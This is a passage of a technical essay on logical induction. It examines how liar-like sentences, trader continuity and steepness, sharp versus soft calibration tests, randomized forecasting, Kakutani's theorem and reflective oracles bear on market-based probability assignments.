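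The condition on today's price can be weaker too, but this allows nothing new for a trader who pays the market price. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) requires only that Skeptic's gain be lower semicontinuous in the current forecast, so the gain at a forecast may be suddenly lower than the gains just beside it, but never suddenly higher. Let T(x) be the trader's order for a sentence at price x. The gain is T(x) · (1 − x) if the sentence is true and −T(x) · x if it is false. At prices strictly between 0 and 1, lower semicontinuity of the first gain rules out an order that is suddenly higher than the orders just beside it, and lower semicontinuity of the second rules out one that is suddenly lower, so the order has to be continuous. The weaker condition helps only gamblers who accept bets that are unfavourable at the forecast's own odds, which that game permits.

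### The liar-like sentence a day later

On day n + 1, a trader with a sharp view of yesterday's price knows whether χₙ is true. If the price was below 0.50 the trader should buy, and otherwise it should sell. To avoid tying up its money for tiny gains, it can ignore errors in today's price smaller than some number ε:

- If yesterday's price was below 0.50, it buys according to the soft threshold for "today's price is below 1 − ε", with width ε.
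- Otherwise, it sells according to the soft threshold for "today's price is above ε", with the same width.

Each share then earns at least ε once the deductive process settles the sentence. The trader also keeps to the earlier limit of one share in open bets. If today's price were wrong by 2ε or more on infinitely many days, the trader would trade infinitely many shares in total and exploit the market. This holds for every ε, so in a market that no such trader can exploit, the price of χₙ on day n + 1 must approach 1 when χₙ is true and 0 when it is false.

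Suppose the pattern has set in by day 100. On day 101, the price of χ₁₀₀ is nearly a dollar if it was $0.4999 the day before, but close to zero if it was exactly $0.50. A difference of a hundredth of a cent on one day becomes a difference of almost a dollar on the next. The construction allows this because it finds today's prices after yesterday's are fixed, and today's prices needn't vary continuously with yesterday's.

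The sharp view also lets a trader profit sooner. A trader that buys a share at 0.4999 can sell it the next day for, say, 0.98. It then holds no shares and has gained about 48 cents in every plausible world, however long the deductive process takes to settle the sentence.

Without the jump, a trader can respond to yesterday's price only through a continuous function such as a soft threshold. A narrower threshold gives a stronger response near 0.50, and the definition of a trader doesn't limit how narrow the threshold can be.

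### One limit on steepness for everyone

Let the steepness of an order be the largest rate, in shares per dollar, at which it changes with today's prices. A soft threshold of width δ has steepness 1/δ. The smoothed trader for the liar-like sentence orders 5 − 10x shares at prices x between 0.40 and 0.60, so its steepness is 10. If every trader were limited to a steepness of at most 1, would the market have less to withstand?

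The smoothed trader can meet the limit by dividing all its orders by 10. It then orders 0.5 − x shares between 0.40 and 0.60, buys a tenth of a share below that interval, and sells a tenth above it. At a price of 0.46 it makes 2.16 cents instead of 21.6. Dividing a trader's orders by a positive constant c divides the value of its holdings by c on every day and in every world. The new values therefore have a lower bound but no upper bound exactly when the old ones do, so the smaller trader exploits the market exactly when the larger one does.

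So any trader whose steepness stays below some fixed number, however large, has a scaled-down copy that stays within the shared limit. If none of these copies can exploit a market, none of the original traders can either, whether the shared limit is 1 or a million. A shared limit can weaken the criterion only by excluding traders whose steepness grows without bound as the days pass.

Scaling down a trader's orders can still change the prices on a given day. Suppose one trader buys one share at prices below 0.29 and sells one at prices above 0.31, with its order changing linearly in between. A second trader does the same around 0.70. At any price from 0.31 to 0.69, the first sells the share that the second buys, so all these prices are fixed points. If the first trader divides its orders by ten, the two orders cancel only at 0.699. The price is then almost equal to the second trader's estimate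 of a share's value, although neither trader's estimate has changed.

### A trader that gets steeper every day

Suppose a market prices χₙ at 0.50 plus or minus 2⁻ⁿ on day n, and no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.50 the price will fall on. A trader with soft thresholds of width 2⁻ⁿ still trades a full share every time and earns at least fifty cents on it. If the trader also keeps to the usual limit on open bets, it exploits this market.

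If a trader has steepness at most 1, its order on day n differs by at most 2⁻ⁿ shares from the order it would place at a price of exactly 0.50. These differences total at most one share over all days, so they are worth at most a dollar. The rest of its trading amounts to betting at even odds on something it can't predict. If the steep trader divided its order on day n by 2ⁿ to meet the limit, its total profit would be less than a dollar.

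Growing steepness doesn't always put a trader out of reach of the limit. If the price were 1/n away from 0.50 on every day n, a trader with widths of 1/n could divide its order on day n by n. It would then make at least 1/(2n) on day n, and its total profit would still grow without bound. But if the market made such an error only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the reduced profits would have a finite sum.

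For liar-like sentences, we can say fairly exactly what would be lost under the limit. The gap is the distance between 0.50 and the price of χₙ on day n. When the gap is small, a trader with a fixed width trades a number of shares proportional to it, so the gaps must have a finite sum for the market to withstand that trader. Gaps of 2⁻ⁿ are small enough, but gaps of 1/n are not, because their sum is infinite.

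The full class requires far more. Garrabrant and colleagues prove Paradox Resistance with widths of 1/n, but their argument works for any widths that a program can write into its formulas in polynomial time. Repeated squaring can make these widths extremely small. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so n short lines can produce a steepness of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. In a logical inductor, the gap must eventually be smaller than the corresponding width.

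The gap can't be zero from some day on, because a steady seller would then exploit the market. So on infinitely many days, the price is a fraction c/d that is extremely close to 1/2 but not equal to it. Such a fraction differs from 1/2 by at least 1/(2d), so d must have at least 2ⁿ binary digits. If day 30 is one of these days, its price needs more than a billion digits. No polynomial-time program could write out the prices of a logical inductor. Traders with a shared limit on steepness would not force the gap to shrink this fast.

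Even these very steep traders can't reproduce the effect of a jump on the following day. On day n + 1, a continuous trader can respond to yesterday's price of χₙ with the steepest formula its program has time to write. But a program on day n could have written an equally steep formula, and the market has already made the gap too small for it. The trader therefore places almost the same orders whether the price was just below or just above 0.50, and these orders put no pressure on χₙ to move towards 1 or 0 on day n + 1. Allowing jumps at past prices thus appears to strengthen the criterion without invalidating the existence proof.

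### How precisely traders see the price

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reading continuity as finite-precision access to prices. A trader's steepness determines how much precision it needs. A trader with steepness 10 must know the price to within 0.0001 to get its order right to within a thousandth of a share. For the same accuracy, the trader with widths of 2⁻ⁿ must know the price to within about a billionth on day 20. After ten squarings, a trader would need more than 300 decimal places. Finite precision is enough for any one trader on any one day, but no single level of precision is enough for all traders, or even for some individual traders on every day. This reading applies only to today's prices, since the construction can let traders see old prices exactly.

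Although the definition bans jumps, traders that grow steeper over time can largely reproduce their effects. If a sentence costs 0.49 every day, the trader with widths of 2⁻ⁿ places exactly the jumping trader's order from day 7 on. The two keep differing only if the price approaches the threshold about as fast as the widths shrink, or faster. The prices of liar-like sentences behave this way, so each day the market can set a price at which the steep trader orders almost nothing.

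When the steep traders' order is graphed against the price, the sloping line through 0.50 becomes a vertical line from +1 to −1 as the width shrinks, and that line still passes through zero. The jumping trader's graph has a gap there instead, so the steep traders do not turn into the jumping trader in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a possible variation on their framework in which traders specify a range of acceptable trades at each price, subject to a form of continuity suited to ranges. Such a trader could jump at 0.50 if it accepted every order from +1 to −1 at that price, and the market could then set the price at 0.50 and give it an order of zero.

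A logical inductor's beliefs also depend on whether a price is exactly 0.50 or only very close to it. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that is true exactly when its price on some future day is below 0.50. Conditional on that price being exactly 0.50, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. If the condition is only that the price will be extremely close to 0.50, the probability is about 0.50, since the price could still fall on either side.

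## Calibration tests with a sharp cutoff

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, the events they give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. By the same standard, about 30 per cent of the sentences a market prices near 0.30 should be true. Prices rarely repeat exactly, so a calibration test has to group similar prices and define where each group ends.

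Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, uses a test that splits days into two groups, those with a forecast below 0.50 and the rest. Each day's error is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, minus the forecast. The forecaster passes if the average error tends to zero in every group with infinitely many days. Belot calls this high-low calibration.

Liar-like sentences with the threshold 0.50 make every market fail the test. Since χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.50, every sentence in the low group is true and every sentence in the high group is false. For a sentence with price x, the truth value minus the price is 1 − x in the low group, which is more than 0.50, and −x in the high group, which is −0.50 or lower. At least one group contains infinitely many days, and its average difference stays at least 0.50 away from zero.

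This calculation doesn't depend on how the market sets its prices or which traders are unable to exploit it. In a logical inductor both groups are infinite, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market by steadily buying or steadily selling. The prices approach 0.50, so the average differences approach +0.50 and −0.50.

### Groups with soft edges

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors are calibrated under soft thresholds, which give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1 instead of placing it inside or outside a group. The weights must be expressible features, which vary continuously with the prices, and a program must be able to write them out in polynomial time. Their sum over all days must also be infinite.

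Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can also write out in polynomial time, and suppose the axioms prove or refute each one. Let xᵢ be the price of φᵢ on day i, let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, and let wᵢ be its weight. The average error after n days is

(w₁(x₁ − t₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

By the Recurring Unbiasedness theorem, this average keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero in a logical inductor, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

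Recurring Calibration is the special case of Recurring Unbiasedness in which the weights select sentences with prices between a and b. The weight of a sentence is the smaller of two soft thresholds, one for "the price is above a" and one for "the price is below b". If the total weight is infinite, the weighted frequency of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to the interval from a to b, and if it converges, its limit lies in the interval. This follows from Recurring Unbiasedness because the weighted average price lies between a and b, and the weighted frequency of true sentences differs from that price by the average error.

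The proof needs continuous weights because it turns them into orders. Suppose the average error stayed below −2ε from some day on, leaving the weighted sentences underpriced. A trader could then buy a small multiple of wᵢ shares on each day i until it had bought one share in total, and would eventually earn at least ε. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of such traders, each starting a day later than the last. Their general lemma shows that a logical inductor cannot offer a fixed return to an endless series of traders that each trade a full share. If the weights jumped at a price of 0.50, the orders would jump there too, and the grammar would exclude them.

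To compare the two kinds of test, suppose the first six liar-like sentences have the prices below. The price's distance from 0.50 halves every day, and every soft threshold has a width of 0.1.

| Day | Price of χₙ | χₙ is | Sharp group | Weight for "below 0.50" | Weight for "above 0.50" | Weight for "between 0.30 and 0.70" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | true | low | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | false | high | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
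| 3 | 0.51 | false | high | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.495 | true | low | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5025 | false | high | 0 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.49875 | true | low | 0.0125 | 0 | 1 |

In the sharp test, the low group has an average price of about 0.485 and contains only true sentences, while the high group has an average price of about 0.511 and contains only false ones. In each group, the average price differs from the fraction of true sentences by a little more than 0.51. The interval from 0.30 to 0.70 contains all six sentences at full weight. Half of them are true and their average price is about 0.498, so the difference is about 0.002.

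Softening the cutoff doesn't bring the average errors of the "below 0.50" and "above 0.50" groups any closer to zero. All the weight in the "below 0.50" group still falls on true sentences priced below 0.50. But after six days that group's total weight is only 0.4625, and the "above 0.50" group's is 0.325. If the distances from 0.50 keep halving, the two weights together will never exceed 0.8, which is less than the weight of one fully counted sentence. Recurring Unbiasedness applies only to groups with infinite weight, so these errors don't contradict it.

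If either weight grew without limit, the theorem would be false, so both must stay finite in a logical inductor. The smoothed trader already imposes this limit.

### Why the calibration only recurs

Even when the prices are sensible, the average error can move away from zero between the times it returns there. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The digits are too far along for any efficient program to predict, so 0.50 is a reasonable price for every sentence. Each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is above 90 per cent after a true cluster and below 10 per cent after a false one. The average error passes close to zero as it moves from one extreme to the other.

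A second theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, rules out such swings when the nonzero weights fall only on days so far apart that a program can work out whether each chosen sentence is true before the next chosen day. The average error then converges to zero. For liar-like sentences, one can choose such days by waiting each time until a program could have recomputed the market's price from the previous chosen day. The fraction of the chosen sentences that are true then converges to 0.50.

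### Beliefs about the market's own prices

Soft edges also appear in the theorems about a logical inductor's beliefs about itself. On day n, the market prices both φₙ and the claim "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". By the Introspection theorem, the price of this claim approaches 1 on the days when the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than a margin δₙ, and approaches 0 on the days when the price of φₙ is outside by more than δₙ. The margins can be any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero and that a program can write out in polynomial time.

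With margins of 1/n and an interval from 0.70 to 0.90, the first part covers prices between 0.71 and 0.89 on day 100 and between 0.701 and 0.899 on day 1,000. The theorem gives no time by which the price of the claim will be close to 1.

The theorem would be false without these margins. Take the interval from 0 to 0.50 and let φₙ be the liar-like sentence χₙ. Once the price of χₙ is near 0.50, and so above 0, the claim that this price lies between 0 and 0.50 is true exactly when χₙ is. The market therefore gives the claim almost the same price as χₙ, about 0.50. Without margins, the theorem would require the claim's price to be close to 0 or 1.

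The Self-Trust theorem concerns future prices. A reasoner who trusts their own later judgement would accept that if they are going to consider φ more than 95 per cent likely next month, then φ is at least 95 per cent likely. The version for a logical inductor pairs each day n with a later day and uses s, the soft threshold for "the price of φₙ on the later day is above p". The market prices on day n give an expected value for s, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities under those prices. They also give an expected value for a quantity that equals s if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that the second expected value is at least p times the first, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows.

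Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a sharp version of self-trust would be false. Their example is again the liar-like sentence φₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on the later day is below 0.50. "φₙ is true and its later price is at least 0.50" is then a contradiction, so the market gives it a probability close to zero. Sharp self-trust would require that probability to be at least half the probability that the later price will be 0.50 or higher. The market on day n can't predict which side of 0.50 the later price will fall on, so it gives a price of 0.50 or higher a probability of about 0.5. The contradiction would therefore need a probability of about 0.25, but its actual probability is about zero.

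The soft version holds for this sentence because the later price will be so close to 0.50 that s is almost zero even if the price is slightly higher, which makes both expected values negligible. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the soft theorem more desirable as well as weaker, since it lets an inductor expect to be right where its future self will face a paradox. The sharp rule would make the inductor defer to a later price of 0.5001 for φₙ, even though that price makes φₙ false.

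### Forecasters whose forecasts are known in advance

Statisticians met the same obstacle three decades before logical induction. Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster, who starts from a consistent set of probabilities and updates them on the evidence, assigns probability 1 to being calibrated. He doubted that any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

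In his proof, when the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), which is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2 and 1 − x if x is greater. On days when the forecast is 0.30, for example, it rains 80 per cent of the time. No x satisfies f(x) = x, so no forecast that the forecaster uses repeatedly matches the frequency of rain on the days it is used. f has no fixed point because it jumps at 1/2. If f were continuous, the argument that gave a price for a single continuous trader would also give a forecast with f(x) = x.

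A forecaster could still come close to calibration against this function by always announcing 0.5001, because it would then rain on 49.99 per cent of days. Belot describes a harsher opponent, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.50. This rule has the same structure as the liar-like sentence, and it makes every deterministic forecaster fail the high-low test by at least 0.50. A forecaster who picks the forecast at random can avoid this failure if the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the forecast.

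Any finite record of snowy and snowless days can be followed by a stretch in which the weather goes against the forecast every day, until the average difference in one group is at least 0.25 in size. Belot uses this to prove that the sequences on which a given forecaster passes the high-low test form a meagre set, which topologists regard as negligible. A meagre set can still have probability one, and Dawid's theorem says that a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability one to the set of sequences on which they are calibrated.

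*Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) avoids the problem by replacing sharp groups with weights of limited steepness. It constructs a deterministic forecaster that is weakly calibrated, meaning that for every such weight function w, the average over all days of w(xᵢ) · (tᵢ − xᵢ) tends to zero, whatever the outcomes. This average divides by the number of days, whereas Recurring Unbiasedness divides by the total weight, so a group with a negligible share of the days automatically passes the weak calibration test. In the six-day example, the weak calibration error for "below 0.50" is about 0.041. If the distances keep halving, the error falls below 0.0003 by day 1,000.

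*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) introduced smooth calibration, which groups days with nearby forecasts before comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. Suppose it rained on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. An exact test finds large errors in both groups, but across the two groups it rained on 90 of 300 days, which is 30 per cent. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the weather. They use a fixed-point argument, and *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gave a simpler proof.

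If the opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, Foster and Hart's forecaster can announce 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days. It then rains every other day, and every forecast is close to 50 per cent.

A logical inductor can't price liar-like sentences in this way. If even days have a weight of 1 and odd days a weight of 0, the sentences with nonzero weight are all true but cost about fifty cents. This violates Recurring Unbiasedness, and a trader could profit by buying on even days. Smooth calibration groups days only by their forecasts, while Recurring Unbiasedness also covers groups that depend on the date, the prices of other sentences, or anything else that a program can write into an expressible feature in polynomial time.

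The forecasting theorems can give useful rates because the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) describes an earlier deterministic algorithm that limits the calibration distance, which is the total amount the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. After T days, this distance is at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 days, the bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

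Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster can guarantee an error of smaller order than √T. In their proof, the opponent makes rain more likely whenever it has rained more than forecast so far, and less likely whenever it has rained less. This makes it harder for the forecaster to make up for old errors by skewing new forecasts.

### Decisions that depend on a cutoff

Losing sharp calibration matters most to someone who takes one action above a certain probability and another below it. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) links exact calibration to decisions through swap regret, the amount a decision-maker could gain by systematically reinterpreting the forecasts. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who relies on the forecasts has swap regret, whatever decision they face.

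Suppose someone can buy or sell one share of each χₙ for fifty cents. They buy when the market's price is at least 0.50 and sell when it is lower. Every sentence they buy is false and every sentence they sell is true, so they lose fifty cents a day, even as the market's smooth calibration error tends to zero. The opposite rule would earn them fifty cents a day.

A gradual response avoids most of this loss. If the same person places the reverse of the smoothed trader's orders, both the orders and the losses shrink to zero as the market's price approaches 0.50. Adding noise to the forecast before acting has a similar effect, because the person then buys almost as often as they sell when the price is just below 0.50. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and Talwar, 2026) proves a bound on the loss from acting on noisy forecasts that depends partly on the smooth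 calibration error.

Even these guarantees can be weak. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that a smooth calibration error of ε often guarantees only a regret of order √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. For example, imagine that the forecast is 0.49 on half of all days and 0.51 on the rest, but it rains on 51 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second. A weight function with steepness at most 1 differs by at most 0.02 between the two forecasts, so the weighted errors almost cancel, averaging at most 0.0002 per day. But if a share pays a dollar when it rains, someone who buys it for 50 cents when the forecast is 0.51 and sells it for 50 cents when the forecast is 0.49 loses one cent a day on average, and could gain one cent by doing the opposite.

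In this example, a decision-maker who noticed the pattern could reverse the rule. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) gives a case where no rule helps. A forecast slightly below 1/2 is equally common in two situations, but the best actions are opposite, so any response to it, even a random one, has regret of order √ε in at least one of them.

For decisions with a fixed cutoff, *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring calibration over intervals of forecasts. This measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, can be estimated from data and supports guarantees for decisions. Distance from calibration can also be estimated from data but doesn't support such guarantees. However, because the intervals have sharp ends, no market can keep Cutoff Calibration Error small on every sequence of sentences.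 If one interval ends just below 0.50 and another begins at 0.50, liar-like sentences produce an error of at least 0.25 per day in one of them.

A sharp cutoff causes no problem if the prices of a sequence of sentences eventually stay at least δ away from it. A soft threshold of width δ then gives the same weights as the sharp one, so the theorems for soft thresholds cover the sharp test. For example, the prices of claims that distant, unpredictable digits of π are 7s approach 0.10, so a cutoff at 0.50 causes no trouble. With a cutoff at exactly 0.10, the theorems no longer guarantee calibration on each side, but calibration may still hold because the digits don't depend on which side of 0.10 the price falls.

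Liar-like sentences are harder because their truth depends on which side of the cutoff their price falls on, and someone can write them for any cutoff. Moving the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.45 removes the problem for χₙ, whose prices eventually all lie above 0.45, but a new sequence can refer to 0.45 instead.

A calibration test can safely use a sharp cutoff on a past price. If a market also cannot be exploited by traders whose orders jump at past prices, the proof of Recurring Unbiasedness appears to extend to weights that jump at past prices, because a trader can still use those weights as its orders. For example, if we sort the liar-like sentences by whether the price of χₙ on day n was below 0.50, both groups pass a calibration test of their prices on day n + 1, because by then the market has learned which sentences are true.

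## Prices drawn at random

The jumping trader profits at any fixed price for the liar-like sentence, but the market could instead choose between two prices by tossing a coin. Suppose the price is 0.49 if the coin lands heads and 0.51 if it lands tails. The trader buys one share if the price is 0.49 and sells one if it is 0.51, so its profit depends on how the sentence's truth is related to the toss.

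| The sentence is | Profit at 0.49 | Profit at 0.51 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| true at either price | $0.51 | −$0.49 | $0.01 |
| false at either price | −$0.49 | $0.51 | $0.01 |
| true at 0.49, false at 0.51 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.51 |

If the outcome doesn't depend on the toss, the trader gains one cent on average, whatever the outcome. Its purchases and sales cancel out, and the cent comes from buying just below fifty cents and selling just above. The average profit is half the gap between the two prices, so prices of 0.499 and 0.501 would reduce it to a tenth of a cent.

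No random draw reduces the trader's average profit to zero. At any price x, the trader's profits if the sentence is true and if it is false add up to |1 − 2x|, which is positive unless x is 0.50. A market that always charged exactly 0.50 could still lose, because the trader sells at that price and makes fifty cents if the sentence is false. But a market can allow small profits, as MarketMaker does. With a gap of 2 · 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the trader's average profit is 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and the total over all days is at most one dollar.

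The gap between the possible prices has to shrink. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers a forecaster whose possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart. The opponent, who knows the odds of the draw, makes the event fail if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 0.50, and makes it happen otherwise. A bettor who may also bet against the random number generator can then become infinitely rich. With equal odds on 0.49 and 0.51, the event happens and the jumping trader averages a profit of one cent. Any other odds raise that average. If 0.51 has a 60 per cent chance, for example, the event fails and the trader averages 0.6 × 0.51 − 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.11, or eleven cents.

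### The odds and the draw

V'yugin's opponent reacts to the odds, which are fixed before the price is drawn. A sentence's truth can also depend on those odds. For example, "The market's chance of drawing a price below 0.50 is at least a half" is true or false before the draw, so a random price limits the trader to a small average profit.

The third row of the table describes a liar-like sentence about the price actually drawn. The trader's formula takes that price as input, and the truth of the sentence depends on it, so the trader makes 51 cents on every draw. Narrowing the gap only lowers this profit towards 50 cents.

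A logical inductor can't avoid sentences of this second kind by using pseudorandom prices. Its prices must form a computable sequence, so a program has to generate any "random" numbers it uses. The axioms can settle what that program outputs, and a sentence can refer to the resulting price. Real coin tosses would avoid this problem, since sentences of arithmetic could describe the odds but not the outcomes. But the prices would then almost surely not form a computable sequence, and the guarantee would hold only as long as the deductive process revealed nothing about a toss that a sentence could depend on.

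### Forecasting against bets with jumps

The restriction is often reasonable in forecasting, because the weather doesn't depend on which number a forecaster's random generator produces. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomised forecasts can achieve calibration almost surely, even with sharp groups. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) gives a version in which, for any positive error Δ, a single randomised method works for every sequence of outcomes.

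Very little randomness is enough to keep the calibration error small. V'yugin describes a method of Kakade and Foster that rounds a deterministic forecast at random to a nearby value. For example, a forecast of 0.503 might become 0.51 with probability 0.65 and 0.49 with probability 0.35, which keeps the average at 0.503. The calibration error over any interval of forecasts then stays within about the size of the rounding.

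Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended this from calibration to betting strategies in general. In their game, unlike the one in *Defensive forecasting*, Skeptic's bets may change discontinuously with the forecast, and Forecaster announces only a probability distribution over forecasts. A player called Reality then announces the outcome, and a random number generator draws the forecast from the distribution afterwards. Forecaster can keep Skeptic's capital bounded unless the generator's numbers fail to look random.

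Their proof, which V'yugin reproduces, doesn't need continuity. Suppose Reality made it rain with a known probability q. Forecaster could announce q, and Skeptic would then gain nothing on average, whatever Skeptic bets at q or at any other forecast. So Forecaster has a good reply to every q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for games with finitely many moves then implies that Forecaster can draw a forecast at random from a single distribution that works whether it rains or not. Forecaster has infinitely many possible forecasts, so the proof first replaces them with a fine grid, which leaves Skeptic a small average gain.

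V'yugin's sketch then takes a limit to reduce this gain to zero or less. That step fails for the jumping trader, whose average profit can't be zero or less for both outcomes. The profit shrinks towards zero as the prices 0.49 and 0.51 move together, but it jumps when they meet at 0.50. The theorem doesn't need this step, because *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* allows Skeptic an average gain of at most ε · 2⁻ⁿ in round n, and these gains add up to at most ε.

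That paper also relates randomising to smoothing. It replaces Skeptic's bet at each forecast with a weighted average of the bets at nearby forecasts, using weights that change continuously. The averaged bet therefore has no jumps, so at some forecast it gains almost nothing. Forecaster then picks randomly among the forecasts near that one, using the weights there as probabilities.

For the jumping trader, let the nearby prices be 0.49 and 0.51. At 0.495 the weights are three quarters and one quarter, so the average order is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 shares. At any price x between the two, the average order is 50 − 100x shares, the same as the order of the smoothed trader with a width of 0.01. It is zero at 0.50, where the weights are equal, so the market picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The paper proves that for any yes-or-no event, two possible forecasts are enough and can be as close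 together as Forecaster likes.

### Kakutani's theorem

A second way to handle a jump is to fill it in. Kakutani's theorem allows this because it extends Brouwer's theorem from maps that send each point to a single point to maps that send each point to a set of points, under two conditions. Each set must be nonempty and convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. The map must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of points approaches x, and points chosen from their sets approach y, then y belongs to the set for x. On a cube, such a map always has a point that belongs to its own set.

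The price-adjustment map for the jumping trader sends prices below 0.50 to 1 and all others to 0, so it has no fixed point. Kakutani's theorem applies if the trader's order at 0.50 can be any number from −1 to +1. The map then sends 0.50 to the whole interval from −0.50 to 1.50, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1. This interval contains 0.50, so 0.50 is a fixed point, and the order that keeps the price there is zero. Allowing only the orders −1 and +1 at 0.50 wouldn't be enough, because the map would then send 0.50 only to 0 and 1.

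The theorem guarantees a price and a matching order, but the jumping trader never places that order, because at 0.50 it sells a whole share. Either the trader or the market therefore has to supply the values that the jump skips. The trader could agree to accept any order in the set, as in the variation that Garrabrant and colleagues mention, or the market could draw prices at random from both sides of 0.50 so that the trader's average order is zero.

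### Oracles that answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses Kakutani's theorem to answer programs' queries about their own behavior. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers, including ones that no program could compute. The paper's oracle takes questions of the form "does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?" M may toss coins and query the same oracle. For now, suppose that M stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

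Let L be a program that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability 0.6, L outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle should always have answered no. If the oracle answers yes with probability 0.4, L outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle should always have answered yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes half the time, which makes L's probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

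On each run, L still outputs the opposite of what the oracle's yes or no seems to predict. The oracle isn't wrong, because its answers are about L's odds, not a particular run. Someone who could bet on L's output after seeing the answer would win every time, just as the jumping trader wins on every sentence about the price actually drawn.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's probability to any accuracy by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can't determine the probability exactly, because a random answer at the boundary may look like an ordinary yes or no. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason the oracle avoids contradictions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

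To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues work with two infinite lists of numbers. One list gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. A map updates both lists:

- The new probability of a yes is 1 if the program's listed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p.
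- The new probability for a program comes from running it for one step. If the step is a coin toss, for example, it is the average of the probabilities for the two states the program could reach, weighted by the odds of the coin. If the step is a question to the oracle, the weights are the listed probabilities of yes and no.

The middle case in the first rule fills in the jump, making the sets convex. It also gives the map a closed graph, because any limit of answers is acceptable when the programs' probabilities approach p. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair of lists that the map can leave unchanged, and these lists describe a reflective oracle. For L, the entries in both lists are 1/2.

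Fallenstein and colleagues apply the oracle to game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. The first player's best choice jumps from tails to heads when the chance that the second plays heads passes 1/2. If both players are programs that query a reflective oracle to find the better choice, the oracle's random answers make each play heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

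### Predictors that can consider themselves

A reflective oracle also helps with a difficulty in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. Roughly, the method averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. No program can compute the resulting forecasts exactly, so a hypothesis that uses them may fall outside the class of hypotheses being averaged. The same difficulty arises when two such predictors predict each other.

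If every hypothesis in a class can query the same reflective oracle, the class can contain its own predictor. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this to construct a class of strategies that includes all computable strategies and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, and one of these hypotheses can be true.

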